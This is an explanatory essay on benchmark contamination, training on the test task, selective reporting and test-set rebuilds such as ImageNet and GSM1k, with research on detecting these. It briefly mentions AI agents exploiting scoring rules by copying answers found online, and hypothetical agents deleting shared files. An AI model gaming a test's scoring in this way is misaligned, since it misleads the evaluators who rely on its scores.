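# Can standard accuracy benchmarks tell reliable AI systems from systems adapted to the benchmark?

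## What a benchmark score measures and what it leaves open

An AI benchmark is a published set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI systems. Most benchmarks resemble a school exam. Every system gets the same questions, a program marks the answers, and the score is the share of right answers. The widely quoted MMLU has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K has word problems in grade-school mathematics. Outside research, technology executives now quote their MMLU results to shareholders, as the computer scientist Moritz Hardt observes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

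People who rely on a benchmark score usually want to know whether the system will dependably do as well on new tasks. A score of 80% could come from a system that will, or from one that its developers have fitted to the test, knowingly or not. Benchmark adaptation is anything that raises a benchmark score more than it raises performance on new tasks of the same kind.

### Why a held-out test works, and when it stops working

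Held-out testing is older than language models. A researcher randomly splits a collection of examples, such as labelled photographs, into a training set and a test set. She trains the system on the first and measures its accuracy on the second, which she has held out until then. According to *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015), the system must be independent of the held-out data for the result to be trustworthy. If nobody used the test items to build the system or to choose it from several candidates, the items are a random sample of the cases it will meet, and ordinary sampling theory applies. For a system with a true accuracy of 80% and a test of 1,000 items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points, so the score will fall between roughly 77.5% and 82.5% in 95% of such tests.

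A test set can easily lose its independence, even if none of its items enter the training data. A researcher who tries fifty settings on the test set and keeps the best one has used the test to choose the system. Dwork and colleagues note that statisticians can correct for this when the researcher fixes the list of candidates in advance. The correction gets much harder when each attempt depends on the results of the last, which is how people normally work. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes the same problem in machine learning competitions, where entrants submit repeatedly to a leaderboard and may begin to overfit, fitting chance features of the held-out data instead of the underlying pattern. As Hardt points out in his essay, practitioners put their test sets on the internet, although under statistical theory access to them should be tightly restricted.

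Large language models made the problem worse because their developers train them on vast crawls of the web. Test designers used to specify the training data too, but now outsiders seldom know what it contains. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) examined 30 language models and found that the developers of 23 had published results on public test sets without adequately reporting how much of the test data was in the training data. The risk is greatest for fixed test sets, whose questions stay the same with every use. A blind test restores much of the lost independence because someone other than the developer keeps the questions and runs the test.

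### Two kinds of accuracy, and the ability behind them

Even on a clean test, one percentage can stand for two quantities, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy in its publication AI 800-3 of February 2026. NIST's *New Report* announcement defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the questions in the benchmark itself, and generalised accuracy as performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The average score may serve as the estimate of both, but the margin of error is wider for generalised accuracy because another draw of questions would have given a somewhat different score. That variation doesn't matter to someone who cares only about the benchmark's own questions. NIST notes that two models may differ significantly on benchmark accuracy but not on generalised accuracy.

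In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that only 16% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A wider margin of error allows for chance in the choice of questions, but not for a model having seen the questions before, because that error always pushes the score upward.

A benchmark score also leaves open which wider set of questions the test represents. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A "construct" is a quantity, such as mathematical reasoning, that nobody can measure directly. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition. Because students may not use calculators, its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's success there would not predict how well it works with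 large numbers, which language models handle badly. At least 27% of the benchmarks in the review took some of their items from whatever data was convenient, and only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out psychology's classical criteria for judging whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Scores on different tests of the same ability should correlate across models (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Mathematics benchmarks that correlated as strongly with a history quiz as with each other would fail the second criterion.

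### Four routes to a high score

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. AI developers target benchmark scores, and they can raise a score in at least four ways without a matching gain in the system's ability.

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It can happen by accident. For example, a teacher might post an exam question with its worked answer on a website, and a developer's web crawler might collect the page. A model trained on that page can later reproduce the answer without being able to solve another problem of the same type.

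Training on the test task means practising the kind of question a benchmark contains without seeing the actual items, much as a student practises on past papers. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) measured its effect by comparing 56 models, some trained before November 2023 and some after. With the same amount of training computation, the newer models scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 higher on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra practice, using about 100,000 items from other multiple-choice tests before MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples before GSM8K. The lead shrank to about half a point on each benchmark, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

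A further experiment suggests that the newer models had not simply memorised MMLU. On two other question sets, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no lead in the usual format, in which the model's answer is the option it rates the most likely continuation of the text. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format, a lead of roughly the MMLU size appeared, so the newer models had become better at the format. The researchers do not regard this as cheating, and it is a real skill of a sort, but it isn't evidence that a model knows more, which is what people tend to conclude from a higher MMLU score. Definitions of contamination vary. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) includes even deliberate practice on data from the test's distribution, while the narrower definition covers only actual test items or near copies, and so distinguishes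 memorising the test from practising its format.

A company can raise its published score without leaked questions or training for the test by reporting only the best of many attempts. If it tests twenty versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 70%, on 500 questions, chance will typically move each score by about two points. If those chance errors are independent, the best of the twenty scores will average about 74%, and the company can truthfully publish it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated this practice on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes rather than correct answers. In the simulation, testing twenty variants privately and publishing the top one added about 50 points on the Arena's rating scale.

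A system exploits the scoring when it meets the rule for earning marks without doing the task. Most scoring rules check little beyond the final answer. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching against a correct response. An AI agent (a system that acts through tools such as a web browser) may therefore find the answer online, copy it and receive full marks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions this shortcut as one reason to generate new test items. Whether an agent can take the shortcut depends on the harness, also called a scaffold, which is the software around a model during a test: its prompts, tools, memory and scoring code.

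### One score, two unknowns

The arithmetic is simplest for contamination. Suppose a model recalls the answers to a share m of the items and solves a share g of the rest through whatever ability it has. It gets all the recalled items right, plus a share g of the remaining 1 − m, so its score s is

s = m + (1 − m)g

A system with m = 0 and g = 0.8 scores 80%. A system with m = 0.6 and g = 0.5 also scores 80%, because 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Many other combinations give the same score.

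| Share recalled (m) | Share of the rest solved (g) | Benchmark score (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 80% |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 80% |

The score s on the old test gives one equation with two unknowns, g and m, and more items from the same leaked source would not help separate them. A second test can separate them if its items are of the same kind and difficulty but were written after the model's training ended. The model has no answers to recall for these items, so its score on them estimates g directly. The system that recalled nothing scores about 80% again, while the one that recalled 60% of the old test falls to about 50%. The recalled share m is then (s − g)/(1 − g), which for the second system is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

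The fall in score equals m(1 − g), so it depends on ability as well as on recall. A system with g = 0.9 that has memorised half the benchmark (m = 0.5) scores 95% on the old items and 90% on new ones. A five-point drop is mild for many purposes, but it can change rankings. A system with g = 0.93 that has memorised none of the benchmark would score 93% on the old items and rank below the first system despite being better.

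The calculation assumes that the recalled items are neither easier nor harder than the rest, and that the new items are as hard as the old ones. If the new items are harder, the score may fall for that reason alone. Small sets of new items also give imprecise estimates. With 100 new items and a true g of 0.5, the score could easily be anywhere between 40% and 60%, which puts the estimate of m somewhere between one half and two thirds.

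Fresh test items don't undo every kind of adaptation. They remove the advantage of reporting the best of many attempts, since luck on the old items does not carry over. They do much less to offset training on the test task, because a model trained on multiple-choice questions will also do well on new ones. They also don't fix loopholes in the scoring code, which remain until someone repairs it.

### What accuracy on new items omits

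Even if a good fresh test establishes that g is 0.8, a prospective user still doesn't know whether the same request will get the same answer tomorrow, whether the system will give any warning when it is wrong, or how much harm its mistakes will do. These are questions of reliability, meaning dependable behaviour in use. Rabanser and colleagues draw their account of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people, and divide it into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They use "safety" narrowly, to mean a limit on how much harm failures do. Their examples are invented, but they make it easy to see what an accuracy score leaves out.

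A system is consistent if it gets the same result each time it runs the same task. An airline's inconsistent AI customer service agent might approve a refund in three runs out of five and refuse it in the other two, with the same customer and the same policy. A common measure of consistency is pass^k, the chance that a system succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task. Two systems with 80% accuracy can differ widely on this measure. If one solves the same 80 tasks out of 100 every time, its pass^5, averaged over the tasks, is 80%. If the other has an 80% chance of success on each attempt at any task, its pass^5 is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. The first system's owner can learn which tasks it fails and stop giving it those tasks, but this wouldn't work for the second system, which is equally likely to fail at any task.

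A system is robust if its performance stays stable under small changes that should make no difference. A travel agent program is not robust if it books the right flight for "Friday morning" but the wrong one for "Friday AM", or if it breaks when a database returns dates in a new format.

Predictability depends largely on calibration, the agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a code-reviewing agent that reports 90% confidence but is right 55% of the time. A rule that blocked every change the agent objected to with high confidence would stall a lot of sound work. Calibration alone is not enough, because an agent that reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in deciding which answers to check. Predictability also depends on abstention. Plain accuracy scoring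 gives zero both to a system that says "I don't know" and to one that gives a confident wrong answer, although most people would much rather deal with the first.

Average accuracy reveals least about how much harm a system's errors cause. For example, two file-management agents could each have 80% accuracy. One sometimes puts a document in the wrong folder, while the other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive and once overwritten a configuration file that took engineers hours to rebuild.

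### Ranking systems and depending on them

Hardt offers a qualified defence of accuracy benchmarks. He concedes nearly everything that critics say about gaming, overfitting and poor transfer to the real world, and calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". But he argues that they are useful for ranking models. Accuracy figures do not carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but rankings do to a surprising degree. A laboratory can therefore use a benchmark to find out which of two designs is better, even if the absolute numbers are wrong. The evidence that rankings carry over comes mostly from image recognition.

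The recall equation shows when the ranking should be right. If m is the same for every system and below 1, a higher g always produces a higher s, so the order is right even though every score is inflated. If m differs, the order can be wrong. A system with m = 0.6 and g = 0.5 scores 80%, while one with m = 0 and g = 0.75 scores 75%. Hardt acknowledges that language models have had unequal preparation for a test, and that a worse model may have had more of it.

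Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. When they tested the models without further training, the average τ was 0.52. Ignoring ties, that means two benchmarks put a given pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time. After the researchers trained every model on the same material for each benchmark, τ rose to 0.76, or about 88% of pairs. Rankings can therefore agree more closely, but this requires extra training for every model compared, and the new rankings reflect the models' potential after adaptation. Zhang and colleagues accept that direct testing remains useful for judging a model as it stands. Their models were also small, with no more than 14 billion parameters.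 Quanta Magazine's interview with Hardt, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), summarizes his view that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be repaired.

Rabanser and colleagues, a Princeton group that includes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, argue from the user's perspective that accuracy alone is weak evidence of dependability. In measurements on 15 models, they found that reliability had improved far less than accuracy. They accept that greater capability would make a system reliable if it reached 100% accuracy, since a system that is always right is also consistent and can safely claim full confidence, but they point out that current agents are nowhere near that on realistic tasks. Below 100% accuracy, two systems with the same score can fail in quite different ways.

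Both positions could be true at once. A benchmark might correctly rank one system above another when neither is fit to work unattended. The positions conflict when a buyer treats the higher rank as a sign of greater dependability. Whether the buyer is right depends on whether consistency, calibration and other aspects of reliability improve along with accuracy. It also depends on the job. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the others may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable where nobody does.

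## Test sets rebuilt from scratch: ImageNet and grade-school arithmetic

If a high score comes partly from adaptation to particular test items, it should fall on new items of the same kind. Researchers have built such tests for image recognition and school arithmetic. Their experiments date from 2018 to 2024, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, so the figures don't describe current models. Anyone who repeats the comparison on a current model will still face the same difficulties of making the new items as hard as the old ones and producing enough of them.

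### Rebuilding two image tests

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and programs are tested on naming the object in each test photograph. In 2012, as Quanta Magazine recounts, an eight-layer neural network called AlexNet easily beat the other programs on this test and started the boom in deep learning. CIFAR-10 is a similar test with much smaller pictures and ten categories. By 2019 researchers had competed on both for almost a decade, and many of them had adjusted their models' settings directly on the test pictures. If repeated use spoils a test set, the damage should have been visible in these two.

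Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating each benchmark's original procedure, starting from the same sources. They took the new CIFAR-10 images from Tiny Images, the larger collection that CIFAR-10's creators had used. They took the new ImageNet images from the photo site Flickr and considered only pictures from about the same period as the originals, because cars and mobile phones have changed since then.

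Paid students had labelled the original CIFAR-10, so two graduate students on the team then labelled the new pictures for it. For ImageNet, the team hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, as ImageNet's creators had. Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures and ticked the ones that showed a named object, such as a goldfish. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who ticked it is the picture's selection frequency. The grids also included some of the original test pictures, so the researchers could measure how selection frequencies varied within each category of the old test. They then sampled ten new pictures per category with the same spread of frequencies and checked the labels by hand. The new tests had 10,000 pictures for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

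Every model did worse on the new pictures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The same team had found falls of 4 to 10 points in an earlier CIFAR-10 rebuild (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*).

| Test | Model | Old score | New score | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
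| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Recht and colleagues equate the drop in ImageNet accuracy with about five years of progress. They base this on a more lenient score, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's five best guesses. By that measure, the score of the best model of 2018 fell from 96% to 90%, between the winning scores of 2013 and 2014.

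The order of the models hardly changed, however, and the old score predicted the new one very well. On ImageNet the relation was close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

A model with 75% on the old test would get about 63% on the new one. On CIFAR-10 the slope was steeper, at 1.69. A slope above 1 means that each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than one point on the new one.

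### How large a fall has to be

A model will score somewhat differently on two random sets of questions even if it has adapted to neither. If its true accuracy is p and each test has n items, the standard error of the difference between its two scores is √(2p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.8 and n = 1,000, this is about 1.8 points. Chance alone will keep the difference within 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.5 points, in 95% of cases, so a model that scores 80% on the old test and 77% on the new one may not have adapted at all. To detect a one-point gap at the same accuracy and confidence level, each test would need about 12,300 items.

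The drop in accuracy on the new ImageNet test set was more than ten times the smallest detectable gap, which is about 0.9 points for 50,000 old images, 10,000 new ones and an accuracy of 75%.

A smaller gap is statistically significant when two models are compared on the same test, because the easy and hard items are the same for both. Only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If two models are both right or both wrong on 85% of 1,000 items, a gap of about 2.4 points is enough. This is one reason rankings are steadier than scores.

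### Adaptation or harder pictures

After ruling out chance, Recht and colleagues had two explanations left for the fall in accuracy. The models might have adapted to the old test pictures, or the new pictures might be harder despite the care taken in choosing them. Either could explain a single model's fall, so the researchers compared models from different years. Later models came from more rounds of tuning on the same test, so they should have lost more accuracy if adaptation had caused the fall, but they lost less.

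The percentages exaggerate that advantage, though. Recht and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model in which each picture has a difficulty and each program has a skill s. If the difficulties in a test follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the program's accuracy is

Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the new test has a higher μ and the same σ, the number inside Φ falls by the same amount for every program. The CIFAR-10 results fit this closely. A reduction of 0.45 takes the best program from 98.4% to 95.5% and the random-features program from 85.6% to 73.0%, almost exactly the measured scores. The best program lost fewer points mainly because it was near the top of the scale, and there is no need to suppose that it coped better with unfamiliar pictures. But it did not cope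 worse either, as it would have if adaptation had been building up over the years. The researchers caution that their formula is an illustration and may not be the true explanation.

The team built two more test sets from the same pool of ImageNet candidates. One contained only pictures that at least 70% of workers had ticked, and the average model scored 3.2 points lower on it than on the original test set. The other contained the most frequently ticked pictures in each category, and the average model scored 2.1 points higher. Average accuracy varied by about 14 points across the three new sets, even though all had correct labels and came from the same website. On CIFAR-10, people did about as well on the new pictures that gave the models most trouble as they had on the original ones.

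Recht and colleagues concluded that harder pictures were the more likely cause. They could not rule out a form of adaptation that caused about the same drop in accuracy for every model, since this would leave both the models' ranking and the trend unchanged.

### Where the harder pictures came from

The new ImageNet pictures had about the same average selection frequency as the old ones (73%, against 71%). *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that this match was misleading. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how many people in general would tick a picture. Flickr's search results contain many poor pictures, while ImageNet's creators had already removed most of theirs. When seven or eight workers out of ten tick a Flickr picture, it is therefore more likely to be a mediocre picture that got lucky than a good one that got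 unlucky. For an old ImageNet picture with the same result, the opposite is more likely.

Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching two piles of coins. The coins in one pile always land heads, and those in the other are fair. Someone tosses every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that came up heads each time. These fair coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but about half of their next tosses will be tails.

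The researchers collected new judgements from 40 workers per picture. The old pictures now had an average selection frequency of 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%. Both figures were higher than before, probably because the team screened its workers. They also reanalysed the original data using five workers' judgements per picture instead of ten, and the fall in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise in the judgements was causing it. After correcting for the bias, they estimated that 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7-point fall remained unexplained. The slope of the line relating old and new scores dropped to about 1.0.

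Adaptation could account for some or all of the remaining 3.6 points, but so could differences between the two groups of workers. Before the correction, a one-point gain on the old test appeared to correspond to a gain of more than one point on the new test. The corrected figure is about one point, which still supports the past use of ImageNet to measure progress.

### A cleaner test on Kaggle

Randomly splitting one collection into two parts avoids the matching problem, and the competition website Kaggle does this routinely. Entrants submit answers for a whole test set without knowing which items count toward the public score and which toward the private score. They see only their public scores during the competition, and the private scores decide the winner. Because the two parts are normally equally hard, a public score well above the private score suggests adaptation. *A Meta-Analysis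 of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) used data from 120 of these competitions.

Roelofs and colleagues looked most closely at the 34 competitions that used plain accuracy. In most of them, the average difference between public and private scores was within 2 points and was as often negative as positive. Five had larger gaps, but in each case the test set was very small (one public test had 90 items), came from only a few people, or had a split that was not properly random. Among the top tenth of entries, where adaptation should be greatest, gaps were larger than chance would produce but typically below one point. The researchers suggest using at least 10,000 test items as a reasonable protection.

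Adaptation does happen when people try hard enough. In a Higgs boson competition with close to 2,000 participants, the team that led the public leaderboard finished eighth on the private one. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. *MLE-bench* (2024), a benchmark that enters AI agents in past Kaggle competitions, grades them against the private leaderboard because some human entries had overfitted to the public one.

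### Why reuse did so little damage

Statistical theory had allowed for much worse. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) give two formulas for how far a test score can stray from true accuracy when researchers try k models on n items. If they choose all the models in advance, the error is on the order of √(log(k)/n). If they choose each model based on earlier results, it can be as large as √(k/n). For 1,000 models and ImageNet's 50,000 test images, the formulas give about 1 point and 14 points. Researchers had in fact chosen their models based on earlier results, so the larger figure applied, and an error of that size would make the benchmark useless.

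Mania and colleagues argue that the worst case requires very different models, and that real models are too similar. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of pictures, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been unrelated. When two models make nearly the same mistakes, luck with the test items helps both or neither, so testing the second adds little chance of finding a misleadingly high score. Testing a hundred similar models is effectively like testing far fewer unrelated ones.

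Other explanations may apply. Blum and Hardt pointed out that researchers learn less about the test set if they look only at whether a new model beats the best one so far. When Blum and Hardt rescored 1,785 Kaggle entries with a leaderboard that works this way, the final rankings barely changed. Mania and colleagues cite evidence that tests with many categories are harder to overfit.

These explanations concern programs that learn from a fixed set of training pictures and are influenced by the test only through their scores. They don't hold when the training data includes the test questions and answers, as it may for a language model.

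### A twin for GSM8K

By 2024, GSM8K, a set of school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021, was the usual test of elementary mathematics for language models. Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI commissioned a matching set of 1,205 new problems, GSM1k, for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024).

The team used only human writers, to keep out problems that a language model might reproduce from its training data. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that needed a given number of steps and wrote a new one with the same number. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the writer's answer, and the team discarded any problem on which the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the quality checks. Because large numbers are difficult for language models, the team then removed problems until the answers in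 the new test were similar in size to those in GSM8K.

The number of steps is only a rough guide to difficulty, and the ImageNet case shows that a rough match can mislead. But Zhang and colleagues also checked the finished test using measures they had not used to choose the problems. Nineteen people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five and were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Fourteen other people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, and 4.36 from GSM1k. Two language models that predate GSM8K's publication, or whose training data does, did about equally well on both tests. GSM1k was therefore about as hard as GSM8K, or slightly easier.

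Some models nevertheless lost up to 8 points. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k in almost every size and version, and Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama showed the same pattern more weakly. Several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard also had large drops in accuracy. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, lost little or no accuracy.

For two tests of this size and an accuracy of 80%, chance is an unlikely explanation only for gaps above about 3.2 points. Many models' scores fell by less than that, so the pattern within a family is stronger evidence than any one model's result. The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the models answered the same new problems, and a selection that happened to be harder would have lowered every model's score. The leading models' steady scores make such a selection unlikely.

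A model whose score fell could still do more than repeat memorized answers. Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training).

### How much of the fall was memorisation

A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, and this tends to be higher for text from its training data. Zhang and colleagues measured how probable each model found the GSM8K test problems and compared the result with the model's fall on GSM1k. If memorised problems caused the falls, the models that found GSM8K most probable should have fallen most. The rank correlation was 0.36, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. (The paper's summary gives the same number as the square of the correlation, which would make the relation stronger.)

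One exception was Math-Shepherd, a version of a Mistral model with extra training in mathematics, which had one of the largest falls in accuracy but assigned the GSM8K text a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that scored each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this passed on information about how to solve GSM8K problems without revealing the problems themselves. The Llemma models were also exceptions. They assigned the text a high probability, and their developers had reported a few GSM8K problems in the training data, but their accuracy barely fell. So a few leaked problems may do no harm, and a model can become fitted to a benchmark even if none leaked. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained on similar material, or used benchmark scores to choose which saved version of a model to release.

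Zhang and colleagues consider two reasons why the strongest models' scores hardly fell. Their developers may have been more careful to keep test problems out of the training data, or the models may have been good enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. The researchers favour the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not fall, and it would be odd for the company to keep test problems out of the training data for only its largest model.

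If a model has memorised a share m of the old test and can solve a share g of new problems, its score falls by m(1 − g) on the new test. A model with g = 0.95 that has memorised 30% of GSM8K would therefore fall by only 1.5 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance with two tests of this size. With g = 0.5, it would fall by 15 points. The steady scores of the leading models therefore show that they could do school arithmetic, but not that their training data was clean. In June 2024 the best models already had reported scores above 95% on GSM8K, and for later models that do even better, comparing scores with GSM1k would be even less informative. The team had also promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, after which its problems could enter training data.

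### New numbers in old questions

Altering old problems takes less work than writing over a thousand new ones by hand. GSM-Symbolic, for example, changes the names and numbers in GSM8K questions. One GSM8K problem asks how many pages James writes in a year if he writes a 3-page letter to 2 friends twice a week. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624. If Maria writes a 4-page letter to 3 friends twice a week, the answer is 1,248. A model that has memorised "624" will get Maria's problem wrong, but a model that has memorised the sequence of multiplications will get it right and might still fail on a problem with a different structure.

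GSM1k contains such problems, so it covers more of what people mean by arithmetic ability. Altered questions, however, keep exactly the same structure, so nobody has to match it by judgement. They still need carefully chosen numbers, since larger ones make the calculation harder for a language model. An earlier project turned test questions into templates and filled in new numbers each time. Zhang and colleagues object that such templates cover only a tiny part of the possible problems. That project's results on the MATH benchmark did suggest contamination, even in leading models. MATH problems are harder than school arithmetic, so a model that relies on memory to solve them can lose more accuracy when the questions change.

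### From a stable ranking to a useful benchmark

Hardt's argument that rankings carry over to new tests relies heavily on results like those for ImageNet. He co-wrote the Kaggle study and the study of model similarity, and published a book on benchmarks in 2026. The ImageNet evidence is strong for comparing one design with another. It spans a decade of research, from programs with 21% accuracy to programs with 83%.

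The scores range so widely that most pairs of models are easy to rank. The ranking is least certain among the leaders, which are the models people usually choose between. PNASNet and NASNet were 0.4 points apart on the old test, but on the new one they were nearly level and their order reversed.

The ImageNet ranking also held on the new test set because the models had all been trained in much the same way. Language models are trained in more varied ways, and a ranking on GSM8K alone would have favoured Phi and Mistral models over rivals that were as good at new problems.

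Even a ranking that holds on every new test can be wrong for a particular user. Suppose 90% of test items are ordinary and 10% belong to a special group, such as photographs taken at night. Model A gets 90% of the ordinary items right and 50% of the special ones, for an average of 86%. Model B gets 84% and 70%, for an average of 82.6%. A ranks first on the old test and will also rank first on a faithful rebuild, which has the same mixture of items. But B is the better choice for someone who works mainly with night photographs. OODSelect, a 2025 project from MIT, searched for groups like this and found some in which the models that are better on average do worse. A new test drawn from the same mixture will not reveal such a group unless someone scores that group separately.

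## Models adapted to a benchmark on purpose

GSM1k found that some models did worse on new arithmetic problems, but the reason had to be inferred because most of the training data could not be inspected. An experimenter who adapts a model on purpose knows what data the model was trained on, and can test whether its benchmark score, or any other measurement, reveals the adaptation.

### Copies of a test in the training data

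In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) added the test set of the MATH benchmark, 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions, to the training data of small language models. They trained the models from scratch, with the Qwen 3 design and between 34 million and 344 million parameters, on web text containing 0, 1, 3, 10, 32, 100, 316, 1,000 or 3,162 copies of the test set. Each copy replaced an equal amount of web text, so the contaminated models got no more training than the clean ones.

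With up to 10 copies, the models scored about as badly as clean models, which solved almost nothing. At around 100 copies the scores jumped, and the most contaminated models came close to 100%. The researchers then reworded the problems without changing the numbers, and separately changed the numbers without rewording. On both, the contaminated models fell back to the level of the clean ones, which was 0.04% at best. In the recall equation from the first section, g was practically zero and m was the whole score.

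For models this small, a hundred copies of the test set is a large share of the training text. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and the largest model trained on about 6.9 billion, so 100 copies made up 2% of its training text. For the smallest model, they made up about a fifth. Leading models train on trillions of tokens, so a benchmark is unlikely to reach such a share by accident. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that further training on fresh text weakened the effect. But larger models gained more from the same number of copies, so the threshold of 100 probably doesn't apply to them.

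Accuracy was a poor guide to small doses. Cross-entropy loss is more sensitive: it measures how improbable a model finds a text, in this case the reference solutions. The researchers fitted the loss L to a curve,

L = F + K × C^(−b)

where C is the amount of training computation, K and b are fitted constants, and F is a floor that the loss approaches as computation grows. For clean training data the floor was 3.594. With one copy of the test set in the training data, almost every model got below that floor, and with 316 copies the floor itself fell to 0.0347. Read literally, this means that a single copy was worth more than unlimited honest training. That reading extrapolates from five small models to infinity and deserves little weight, but the drop in loss is a direct measurement, and it came at a dose that left accuracy near the baseline.

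The team also found a bug in the scoring code of the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used testing program. The program gave MATH's own reference solutions a score of only about 70%, because it removed a marker it needed to recognise the answers. Its developers have since fixed the bug, but MATH scores from versions before August 2025 may be too low.

### Reciting a solution without a slip

A language model writes one token at a time. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, and at higher temperatures it sometimes picks a less probable one. A model reciting a memorised solution can make a mistake at any token. If it has a 99% chance of continuing correctly at each step, it will reproduce a solution of 100 tokens 37% of the time and one of 400 tokens 2% of the time.

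Schaeffer and colleagues found that scores held steady up to a temperature of about 0.56 and then fell quickly. At temperature 1, models trained on 1,000 copies scored about a fortieth of their temperature-0 score, no better than clean models. Models trained on 10 copies or fewer lost only about half of their already tiny scores. For the largest model trained on 316 copies, the higher temperature cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

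The chance of a slip is not really constant, because a memorised text becomes easier to continue as the recitation proceeds. For most models, the loss at token t was roughly

L_t = E + A × t^(−α)

and the chance of reciting T tokens correctly is e raised to minus the sum of these losses. If E is above zero, the chance shrinks exponentially with length. If E is close to zero and α is at most 1, the sum still grows without limit, so the model eventually fails on long solutions, though less abruptly. If α is above 1, the sum levels off, and the model can recite a solution of any length with a fixed chance of success. The researchers estimate that raising the temperature has about the same effect as dividing α by the temperature, so the same model can recite long solutions at a low setting and lose its way at a higher one.

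They suggest that testers could look for contamination by varying the temperature and comparing short solutions with long ones. The contrast was unusually clear in their own models because those models could not do mathematics. A capable model might solve some of the problems whose solutions it failed to recite, and its score would then fall much less.

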